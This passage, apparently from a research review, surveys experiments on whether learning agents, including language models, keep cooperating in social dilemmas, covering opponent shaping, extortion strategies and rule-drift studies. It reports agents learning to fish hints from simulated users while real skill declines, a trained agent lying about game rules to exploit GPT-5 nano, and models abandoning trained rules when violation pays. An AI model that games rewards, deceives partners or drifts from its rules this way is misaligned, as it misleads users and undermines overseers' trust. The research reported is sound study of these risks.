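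They also split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. The decline levelled off and partly reversed at high exploration, but these agents cooperated so little that the researchers had to lower the cooperation threshold from 55% to 15%. Sharing a network therefore seems to have made cooperation more common but also more sensitive to exploration.

Cursor's Composer is also a single network that learns from many different situations. But a language model can use much more of its context than a network that takes five moves as input.

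### Agents trained apart

Agents that have stopped exploring can still fail to cooperate when they come from different training runs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) is the main demonstration. In it, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied developers who train their agents separately, where each developer has a reasonable idea of a good outcome.

Their simplest game is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. An agent that maximises the total reward will choose Bach, because 5 is more than 4. One that maximises the worse-off player's reward will choose Stravinsky. Either agent can coordinate with a partner that follows the same principle,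 but when the two are paired with each other, both get 0 in every round.

A harder version takes place on a grid with coins. Two players can pick up a cooperation coin only by reaching it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each player can also pick up disagreement coins of its own colour without the other's help. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total, but letting the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin gives a more equal outcome. The agents followed a form of tit-for-tat that punished whatever they classified as defection. In the scores below, 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best outcome under one of the two principles.

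| First player | Second player maximises the total | Second player dislikes inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The combination that scores 0.12 scores 0.92 with the roles reversed, probably because the cooperation coin favours the first player. When the second player dislikes inequality, it takes extra coins to make the outcome more equal, and the first player punishes this as defection. With the roles reversed, the first player would tolerate those extra coins, but the second doesn't want them. Stastny and colleagues confirm that agents in this game sometimes mistook an attempt at fairness for defection.

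The usual social dilemmas don't reveal this problem because they have one obvious cooperative outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that agents from separate runs of LOLA, an algorithm for training learning-aware agents, cooperated in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but often failed to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky.

The flexible agents in the table, which accept either principle of fairness, start with one and try the other if their partner seems to be following it. They punish only actions that neither principle would justify. If one agent in the worst combination becomes flexible, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it is. But a flexible agent will end up following the principle of a partner that refuses to change. If that partner keeps learning, it may learn that refusing to compromise gets it a better outcome. If two agents with different principles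 both learned this, they would cooperate as poorly as the original inflexible pair.

### Opponents and users that never change

Although agents trained apart have practised with partners that were also learning, many other agents train against something fixed. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to fight simulated battles against a scripted opponent. The teams won almost every battle in training, but their performance collapsed when the opponent used a different strategy. Teams trained against several kinds of opponent won about 60% of battles against those kinds and about 20% against new ones. Teams that also learned to infer which kind they were facing did only slightly better.

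Teammates shared the same reward, so these failures can't come from a new incentive to betray one another. The teams had learned to coordinate in ways that worked only against the opponents they knew. Kim and colleagues' method, which rewards actions that influence how the opponent responds, improved results against unfamiliar strategies, but they did not test it against opponents that were learning.

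Developers of conversational agents have a similar problem when they use a language model to simulate a human user. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, call it simulator collapse. The simulator tends to produce the same few typical responses, so the agent learns narrow strategies that exploit them. These strategies work poorly with other simulators and with real users.

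*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes how such an agent can appear to improve. One agent was trained with a predictable simulated user, a language model run at a temperature of 0.1, and another with a more varied user at a temperature of 1. The first agent earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, but its real ability at the tasks declined. An agent trained this way can, for example, learn which phrases get extra hints out of the simulator.

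A better simulator helps to some extent. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulator scored higher than those trained with the general model GPT-5.5, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. They did better with all nine simulated users they had not met in training. All nine were models, however, so the gain may not carry over to people.

Fixed opponents and simulators leave an agent unprepared for endogenous non-stationarity, though they don't cause it. An agent that has learned to fish for hints from a simulated user will do worse with a real user who gives fewer. If it keeps fishing, that user may become more guarded, and the agent will then face behaviour it has partly caused.

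### Telling noise from changed incentives

We can diagnose why cooperation failed by asking whether it would return if the agents stopped exploring and knew each other's policies. Two stag hunters who had only lost confidence after a run of bad luck could safely hunt stag again, so learning noise alone caused their failure. The booking systems would keep making phantom reservations because they would still gain from it. Stastny and colleagues' agents would learn that they disagree about fairness, but they would still disagree. The teams that overfitted to one opponent would still need practice against others.

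In a prisoner's dilemma the distinction is less clean, because noise can change the incentives. Take Weng and Lee's payoffs, but with only two players, one of which plays tit-for-tat and chooses at random a fraction e of the time. Cooperating costs the other player D in the current round. It also makes the tit-for-tat player more likely to cooperate in the next round, by 1 − e, and that cooperation is worth 1 + D. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

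γ(1 − e)(1 + D) ≥ D.

With D = 0.25 and Weng and Lee's discount factor of 0.99, cooperation remains the better choice until the partner acts at random about 80% of the time. With D = 0.4, the limit is about 71%. Exploration weakens the link between what an agent does and how its partner responds, and cooperation can withstand less of it in harsher dilemmas, which fits the general pattern they found. Each agent in their study had four neighbours, and an agent that responds to four players at once may respond only weakly to any one of them, so the limits on the grid could be much lower. Some of the collapse they attribute to the shared network may therefore be a reasonable response to neighbours whose behaviour had become too random to influence.

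## How learning during play can produce cooperation

Exploration can end cooperation by making a partner's responses too random to be worth influencing, but learning can produce cooperation. If a partner learns from how an agent treats it, the agent has a reason to treat it well. In several experiments, this has led agents that pursue only their own reward to cooperate. These experiments are the best evidence against the idea that agents that keep learning will eventually defect.

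### Why naive learners defect

Suppose two naive learners begin an iterated prisoner's dilemma by choosing at random, regardless of the previous round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 1.5 a round by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so both start to defect more often. Each then has a partner that cooperates less often, but defecting is still better than cooperating.

Both agents would do better if they learned tit-for-tat. That strategy requires an agent to cooperate with a partner that has just cooperated, which means taking a payoff of 3 when 5 is available. This can be worthwhile if the partner learns to cooperate more as a result. But a naive learner ignores its partner's learning, so it accounts for the lower payoff without considering the future cooperation it could bring.

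Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each agent a policy of five probabilities, which set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In their version of the game, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Over 50 training runs, naive learners paired with each other lost an average of 1.98 each per round, almost the same as if both had always defected.

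Their alternative is LOLA, which takes its name from the paper's title. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the next step a naive co-player would take to increase its own return, and η is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁, so an agent can choose a policy that makes its co-player learn something useful to the agent. Earlier methods predicted the co-player's next policy and found a best response to it, without trying to change it. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) calls LOLA's approach opponent shaping.

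Two LOLA agents lost only 1.06 a round each, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent lost 1.28 a round against a naive learner, which lost 1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who lost 1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that assumed its co-player was using LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it did slightly worse than another LOLA agent did. They did not rule out that a different kind of learner could exploit LOLA.

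The exact version of LOLA needs access to its co-player's policy, which rival developers would be unlikely to allow. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimated the policy from the co-player's moves. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies.

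### Extortion

The unequal result between the LOLA agent and its naive partner suggests that the same ability can also be used to exploit a partner. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) defines extortion strategies as those that guarantee a player a surplus larger than its co-player's by a fixed percentage. A player's surplus is what it earns above the payoff for mutual defection.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that extortion strategies exist and need to remember only one round. In their example, the extortion factor is 3, so the extortioner's surplus is three times its co-player's. With the usual payoffs, the extortioner cooperates with the probabilities in the fourth column below.

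| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Co-player's surplus | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Its surplus minus 3 × co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

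The fifth column is the chance of cooperating next minus the last round's move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In every row, it equals the last column divided by 26. Over a long game, the changes in the fifth column must average zero, because an agent can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's average surplus is three times its co-player's, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants and show that a longer memory wouldn't help the co-player escape.

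If the co-player always defects, both players soon defect in every round and get 1 each. If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the co-player averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The co-player does best by always cooperating, even though it gets much less than the 3 it could get with a fair partner.

A player that adjusts its strategy only to improve its own score will therefore give in. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the adjusting player ended up with the highest score the extortioner allowed, 1.59 a round, while the extortioner got 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. A player that understands that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, and refusing hurts both players. Refusing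 also achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy can't change.

Extortion works badly against another extortioner. If both players use a factor of 3, each player's surplus, meaning its payoff above 1, has to be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both players get 1 a round. Either player would get 1.91 by switching to full cooperation while the other kept extorting, so if both are still learning, each has a reason to become more cooperative.

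*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortioners do very well in head-to-head contests but poorly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies that forgive some defections replace them.

### Cooperation in mixed groups

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses extortion to explain why learning-aware agents sometimes cooperate. The learning-aware agents saw a long series of games, during which a naive co-player updated its policy after each batch. These agents tried to maximise their total reward over the series, so an action could be worthwhile because of what it taught the co-player. The naive co-player considered only one game at a time.

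When Meulemans and colleagues paired the two kinds of agent in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, the learning-aware agents, even if they started out always defecting, learned to extort the naive ones. When the researchers then paired these extorting agents with each other, the agents learned to cooperate with further training. Cooperation also emerged when agents of both kinds trained together from the start. But groups made up only of learning-aware agents from the start remained in mutual defection.

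This last result is surprising because the more far-sighted agents needed short-sighted co-players. Meulemans and colleagues explain that without naive learners, an agent no longer sees a co-player learn during the series of games, so its experience contains no evidence that defecting will make a partner less cooperative or that tit-for-tat will make the partner more cooperative.

The same paper offers a similar explanation for LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates its co-player taking some number of naive learning steps from its current policy. With few steps, the simulated co-player still behaves much like the real one, which is also trying to shape its partner, and the agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated co-player becomes a naive learner that gives in to extortion, so both agents try to extort each other and get little reward. In a test of this explanation, a LOLA policy trained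 with 20 simulated steps extorted a new naive learner trained against it.

Meulemans and colleagues also trained recurrent networks in a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from Melting Pot. They credited each action with the average later reward across a batch of parallel games, because the naive partner learns from the whole batch. These agents got their naive partners to fire their freezing beams less often and did some of the cleaning themselves. They earned about 60% more than agents trained by other methods. Their naive partners did more of the cleaning but still earned about 40% more than they did with those other agents. After training in a mixed group, the learning-aware agents also cooperated with each other.

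### One agent in both roles

In these experiments, the researchers had to decide which agents would be naive and which would be learning-aware. Weis and colleagues, a team at Google that includes Meulemans, suspected that one agent could be both. An agent that learns in context adapts quickly during a game, like a naive learner. Its weights change slowly over many games, so it can also learn to influence other fast learners.

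The learners played an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities. It was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

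Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, each with a small recurrent network. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method for naive learners. Their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its predicted choice towards the action that does better in the simulation. After 20,000 games, the network trains again on all the games so far, so the improved play becomes its new starting point. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds.

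To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to a best response, which for most of these partners was probably to defect. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and d after it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(a − d), so it is worthwhile only if a exceeds d by more than one half. If a and d are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens one time in eight. The strategies in the experiment also responded to their own last move, so the true share may differ.

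The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which responded by cooperating more, as the adjusting player did in Press and Dyson's simulations. But the frozen agent did so within a single game and without any change to its weights. The extortioner earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and about 1.25 when both agents used A2C. The PPI extortioner earned more than its victim but less than the 1 a round it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

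Weis and colleagues next paired two extortioners and let both continue to learn. During each game, each agent's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more, and weight updates reinforced this change. Pairs of PPI agents became cooperative. Pairs of A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. This stage included no fixed strategies, so it resembles what might happen if agents left a diverse training pool and kept learning only from each other. The results suggest that cooperation between such agents could survive, but not reliably.

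When the researchers combined the stages in the mixed pool, learners early in training still tried to extort each other at the start of a game, then cooperated more as the game went on.

Two further experiments show how much this depends on the need to adapt. In one, each learner received a description of its partner at the start of the game. The description gave a fixed strategy's cooperation probabilities, but contained only zeros if the partner was another learner. In the other, the learners trained only with each other. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. A learner that already knows its partner's identity can respond correctly to every fixed strategy without paying attention to how the game unfolds. It therefore doesn't learn to adapt during play, and another learner can't use that adaptation to draw it into cooperation.

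This experiment directly challenges the argument that runtime learning makes trained cooperation worthless, because its agents cooperated only when they had to learn during play. However, the two Google studies share an author and much of their reasoning, so neither independently confirms the other. Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has stable points, where each agent's network predicts as well as it can the play it helps to produce. The proof applies to games in general and doesn't imply that those points are cooperative.

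### Training language models against each other

Language models start with more social knowledge than these small networks, so ordinary reinforcement learning might be less likely to make them defect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played both sides of a game while a standard algorithm adjusted a small set of added weights to increase each player's own reward.

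One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers called the actions A and B and removed the game's name so that the models couldn't just repeat text about it from their training data. In a second game, Split No-Comm, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. Each player claimed an amount of every item, and if the claims on an item exceeded the supply, the players split it in proportion to their claims.

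In a third game, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, each worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. The player with the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors has the higher value, but each player sees only its own hand. Each sends one message before claiming coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other. If the player with the lower value claims none, the other gets all ten, worth 100. Since the roles vary from round to round, players who both give way when their value is lower average 50 a round each, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything.

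Ordinary training made every model greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with rewards above the level for mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then claim all the coins anyway. This resembles the problem of learning after deployment, because the models started with some tendency to cooperate and further learning removed it. Their co-players were also learning, so the models were partly adapting to their own growing greed.

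### What Advantage Alignment changed

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for language models. LOLA is not, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training multiplies each update by the agent's own advantage at that step, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

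A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum covers all earlier steps k.

The sum measures how well the agent has done so far. Suppose the sum is 2, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent takes an action that lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its co-player's by 3. The expression then equals −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes the generous action more likely. If the agent had done badly and the sum were −2, the expression would equal −3.7, and training would make the action less likely. The formula comes from assumptions about how co-players choose actions, but it has nearly the same effect as directly instructing the agent to reciprocate.

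The resulting agents learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperated, and lost little to one that always defected, except in the first round. In Split No-Comm they earned about 86% of the reward from full cooperation, and often responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Training led to high joint rewards with six of the eight random seeds.

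In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment agents with models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Those models got the highest possible reward with each other, but greedy models easily exploited them, much as defectors exploited the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones.

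A harder test is to train a new agent to exploit a fixed partner. Piche and colleagues first did this with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed frozen. After about 150 training steps, their agent earned more than GPT-5 nano, and the gap kept growing. The agent sometimes lied about which hand beat which, and GPT-5 nano accepted both the lie and the unfair split that followed. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

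New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because they could not earn more by being greedy. The experiment used only the six Advantage Alignment agents whose training had succeeded. The result shows that a good reciprocal partner can lead new agents to cooperate, but developers would first have to know that their own agent was a good reciprocal partner.

### Choosing the training partners

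Training with many kinds of co-player predates these results. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 distinct opponents. All the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. More recently, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* used reinforcement learning to find a reciprocal strategy that bases each move on the previous two rounds. It did well against many other strategies and increased cooperation when introduced into evolving populations.

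Even a strategy that does well against a large pool of opponents may not do well against a different pool. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found no single strategy that did well across diverse settings. They also criticise the common practice of judging a strategy by its results against a few opponents chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

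In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, the variety of random strategies made the learners adaptable, which let other learners influence them, rather than preparing them for particular opponents. The random strategies didn't need to teach cooperation, and most of them probably rewarded defection. Piche and colleagues used a much narrower range of opponents. When training with Advantage Alignment, an agent played about half its games against stored earlier versions of itself, so that it would not get stuck defecting against its current version.

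All these experiments are far from deployment conditions. The Google studies used two-player games and mostly small networks, and the language models played games of ten rounds. Unlike the partners in the impossibility proofs, none of these partners tried to defeat the learning algorithm. Cooperation also took much more practice than two deployed agents will have when they first meet. PPI learned from 200,000 practice games between random strategies, followed by 30 phases of 20,000 games each. The A2C agents had still not converged after 70,000 training iterations.

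### Who pays for adapting

How deployed agents treat each other depends heavily on which of them are still updating their weights. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents cooperated only when both adapted during play and both kept updating their weights between games. When only one agent's weights could change, it learned to extort the other. GPT-5 nano was in a similar position to the agent with fixed weights when Piche and colleagues trained an agent against it. A developer that freezes its agent's weights but lets it adapt in context may therefore make it easy for a rival to exploit by training against it.

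A partner that never punishes is the greater problem for trained cooperation. An agent that has learned to find best responses should exploit such a partner, and Weis and colleagues have some evidence that theirs do. During mixed training, their learners mostly defected once they had identified a fixed partner that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting gives a reward of 2 a round instead of 1. If an agent trained this way moved to the orchard with the tolerant picker, it would probably take all the apples, and might do so within days because it has practised testing its partners.

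Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment agents against a constant cooperator and found that both players received close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. Over ten rounds, the agent earns about 30 points by cooperating, although it could have earned 50 by always defecting. The training formula explains this because it makes an agent that has done well with a generous partner more likely to repeat actions that help that partner.

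That restraint might not last if the agent later learned only from its own reward. Ordinary learning should preserve cooperation with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, since this is why newcomers trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. But if the partner always cooperated, ordinary learning would favour defection as soon as the agent tried it. Piche and colleagues did not test this. The experiment would need only an Advantage Alignment agent, a partner that always cooperates, and the same ordinary training that had already made the original models greedy.

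## What happens when language-model agents keep adapting

Letting an Advantage Alignment agent keep learning from its own reward beside a partner that never retaliates would show how long its trained restraint lasts. A simpler test, which needs no partner, is to train a language model to obey a rule and then put it where breaking the rule earns more reward. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with two small models in *Alignment Tipping Process* and counted how often the models broke the rule as they gained experience.

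The paper's title is its name for a change in what governs an agent's behaviour. The agent starts out following the preferences that training gave it and ends up following whatever its environment rewards. Han and colleagues describe this as a phase transition and expect it to reinforce itself once it begins. In round r, the agent reads a prompt that contains its task and its history so far, Hᵣ₋₁. It makes a decision dᵣ, the environment returns a result and a reward Rᵣ, and both join the history:

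Hᵣ = Hᵣ₋₁ ∪ {(dᵣ, Rᵣ)}.

The next prompt contains the longer history. The model's weights never change, so any drift happens within the context, and deleting an agent's history would return it to its round 1 behavior. The definition sets no threshold for how large or sudden a change must be to count as tipping.

### When breaking a rule pays

Han and colleagues wrote 16 role-play situations. In one, the agent is a baker who must buy flour only from store A, although store B is cheaper. The rules had no moral importance, so an agent's moral values would not affect the result. The researchers trained two rule-following versions each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 160 examples. One version used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shifts a model towards the better of two given answers. The other used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers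 and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

They then gave each version 64 new prompts and six rounds in which breaking the rule always earned more. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rule training | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 15.6 |
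| Qwen with DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 |
| Qwen with GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama, no rule training | 50.0 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 23.4 |
| Llama with DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama with GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 12.5 |

Training lowered the starting rate in all four cases, but it clearly slowed the rise in only one, Llama with GRPO. Two of the trained versions drifted further than the model they came from.

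Over six rounds, experience pushed trained and untrained models in the same direction, and the gap between them mostly persisted. Han and colleagues conclude that trained models converge towards the untrained state, citing Llama with DPO, which ended at 45.3%, close to the 50.0% where untrained Llama began. But untrained Llama had reached 73.4% by round 6, so the gap between the two had narrowed only from 31 points to 28. The gap shrank substantially only for Qwen with GRPO, from 19 points to 11.

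The figures don't show an obvious tipping point either. In four of the six rows, more than half of the rise came between rounds 1 and 2, when the agents first saw what their choices earned. After that the rates rose slowly. This looks more like a quick response to payoff information than a disposition that lasts for a while and then breaks down.

A second experiment let Qwen3-8B solve mathematical problems either with a costly tool or by unaided reasoning. Over four rounds of practice on easy problems, the original model's tool use fell from 8% to 2%, and versions trained to prefer the tool stopped using it entirely. The GRPO version's accuracy on hard problems fell from 83% to 54%. Han and colleagues partly blame the lost tool use, but the model had used the tool on only 8% of problems, so this probably explains only a small part of the 29-point fall. The trained versions also started at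 8%, the same as the original, so they had little trained preference to lose.

### Copying successful peers

Han and colleagues also studied how a behaviour spreads when agents can see each other's choices and results. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to "collude". If at least t of them did, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20% of their capital and the others kept what they had. The researchers had trained some versions of the model not to collude. They say a group in this game tips when enough agents have adopted the forbidden behaviour for it to sustain itself.

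When collusion needed four agents (t = 4), the untrained agents colluded 77% of the time in the first round, compared with 57% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. The rates climbed from round to round when collusion needed only two or four agents. When it needed six or eight, early failures led the agents to collude less, often almost never by the last round. At t = 4, the GRPO agents always colluded in the second round if the first had succeeded, but the sample is small. The starting percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, and 56 is the number that one run of each of the paper's seven games would produce. If so, the GRPO agents can have succeeded in the first round of at most five games.

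The payoffs explain much of this. An agent gains 0.2 by colluding if exactly t − 1 others collude and loses 0.2 if fewer do. If more do, its choice doesn't affect its payoff. As in the Stag Hunt, an agent mainly needs to expect that enough others will join. Changing the size of the rewards had less effect than changing t, except in close cases.

It is odd to call this behaviour a failure of alignment, because the colluders were cooperating in the sense used here. In one of the paper's prompts, the agents are asked to invest in a shared public pool and told "Cooperation succeeded!" when enough of them do. They had been trained to hold back, but learned to cooperate by watching others succeed. The experiment is evidence that imitation can override a trained disposition within a few rounds, but the new behaviour is not necessarily defection.

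### Longer memories and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of the same model play social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, where players gain by undercutting each other's claims. They prompted the agents to maximise their long-term reward and told them the probability of another round, for example 99%. The researchers varied how many past rounds each agent could see, from none to 80.

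Liu and colleagues report that agents with longer memories cooperated less in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives examples of how often agents cooperated.

| Model and game | Last 2 rounds visible | Last 10 | Last 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
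| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are averages over whole games, so they compare agents with different memories and don't track one agent as it changes. The count of 18 also includes some weak cases, because Liu and colleagues counted every combination that did not stay above 95% as affected. One was Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

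The direction of the effect is still surprising. In the noisy Stag Hunt, hunters who judged a partner by a hundred rounds were steadier than those who judged by ten, because a run of bad luck is a small part of a long record. That reasoning applies to an agent that reacts to the share of defections, but an agent that reacts to any defection it can see becomes less steady as the visible record grows. Suppose each of two players defects by accident 1% of the time. The chance that an agent sees at least one defection is 4% with two rounds visible and 80% with 80 rounds visible. If the agent retaliates, its retaliation enters the record as well.

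Two further tests support this kind of explanation. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's content, rather than its length, had reduced cooperation. They also paired an agent shown two rounds with one shown 80. In the trust game, the copy of Llama-4-Scout shown 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less than the copy shown two.

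All of this drift happens within a context, so changing the record can reverse it. A developer could limit what an agent remembers about past defections, although the same limit would help a partner that defects only occasionally.

### Does stronger reasoning lead to defection?

Liu and colleagues normally asked the models to write out their reasoning before each move. Without that step, cooperation generally declined more slowly as memory grew. The most extreme result came from the game in which reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most. With 80 past rounds visible, the model cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first.

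With a 99% chance of another round, lasting cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria, so even if greater reliance on reasoning makes agents better at following their incentives, that wouldn't fully explain this result. An agent facing a long record of defection may reasonably expect more of it. As the record grew, the models' explanations contained fewer words about trust and shared benefit, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent.

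An earlier paper, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each copy could remember five rounds. Agents chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without sanctions. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members.

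Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4, and its contributions fell to zero over time. It usually chose the group without sanctions, and it often cited the benefits of free-riding in its explanations. Among other reasoning models, some held their contributions near 10 tokens whatever happened, while others swung between high and low.

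The comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models. OpenAI's o3-mini allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, since the high setting had only one run and was unstable, but it counts against the claim that more reasoning generally reduces cooperation.

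The contrast matters less for newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on dilemmas played only once, and all of them defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning. The models could cooperate when repeated play, binding contracts or similar arrangements made it worthwhile, and they explained most of their decisions in terms of self-interest. Contracts and trusted mediators worked best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the agents kept meeting different partners, as deployed agents are likely to.

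Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition by letting models with higher payoffs take up a larger share of the population. When one of these mechanisms was in place, competition made cooperation more common. The individual agents did not learn, but the result shows that pressure for higher payoffs can favour cooperation when the rules reward it.

### When others defect and nobody punishes them

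In the orchard story, an agent discovered that greed had no consequences. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how language models respond to free-riders. Five agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game, with the full history in their prompts. Each token contributed returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.32 to the agent who gave it. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

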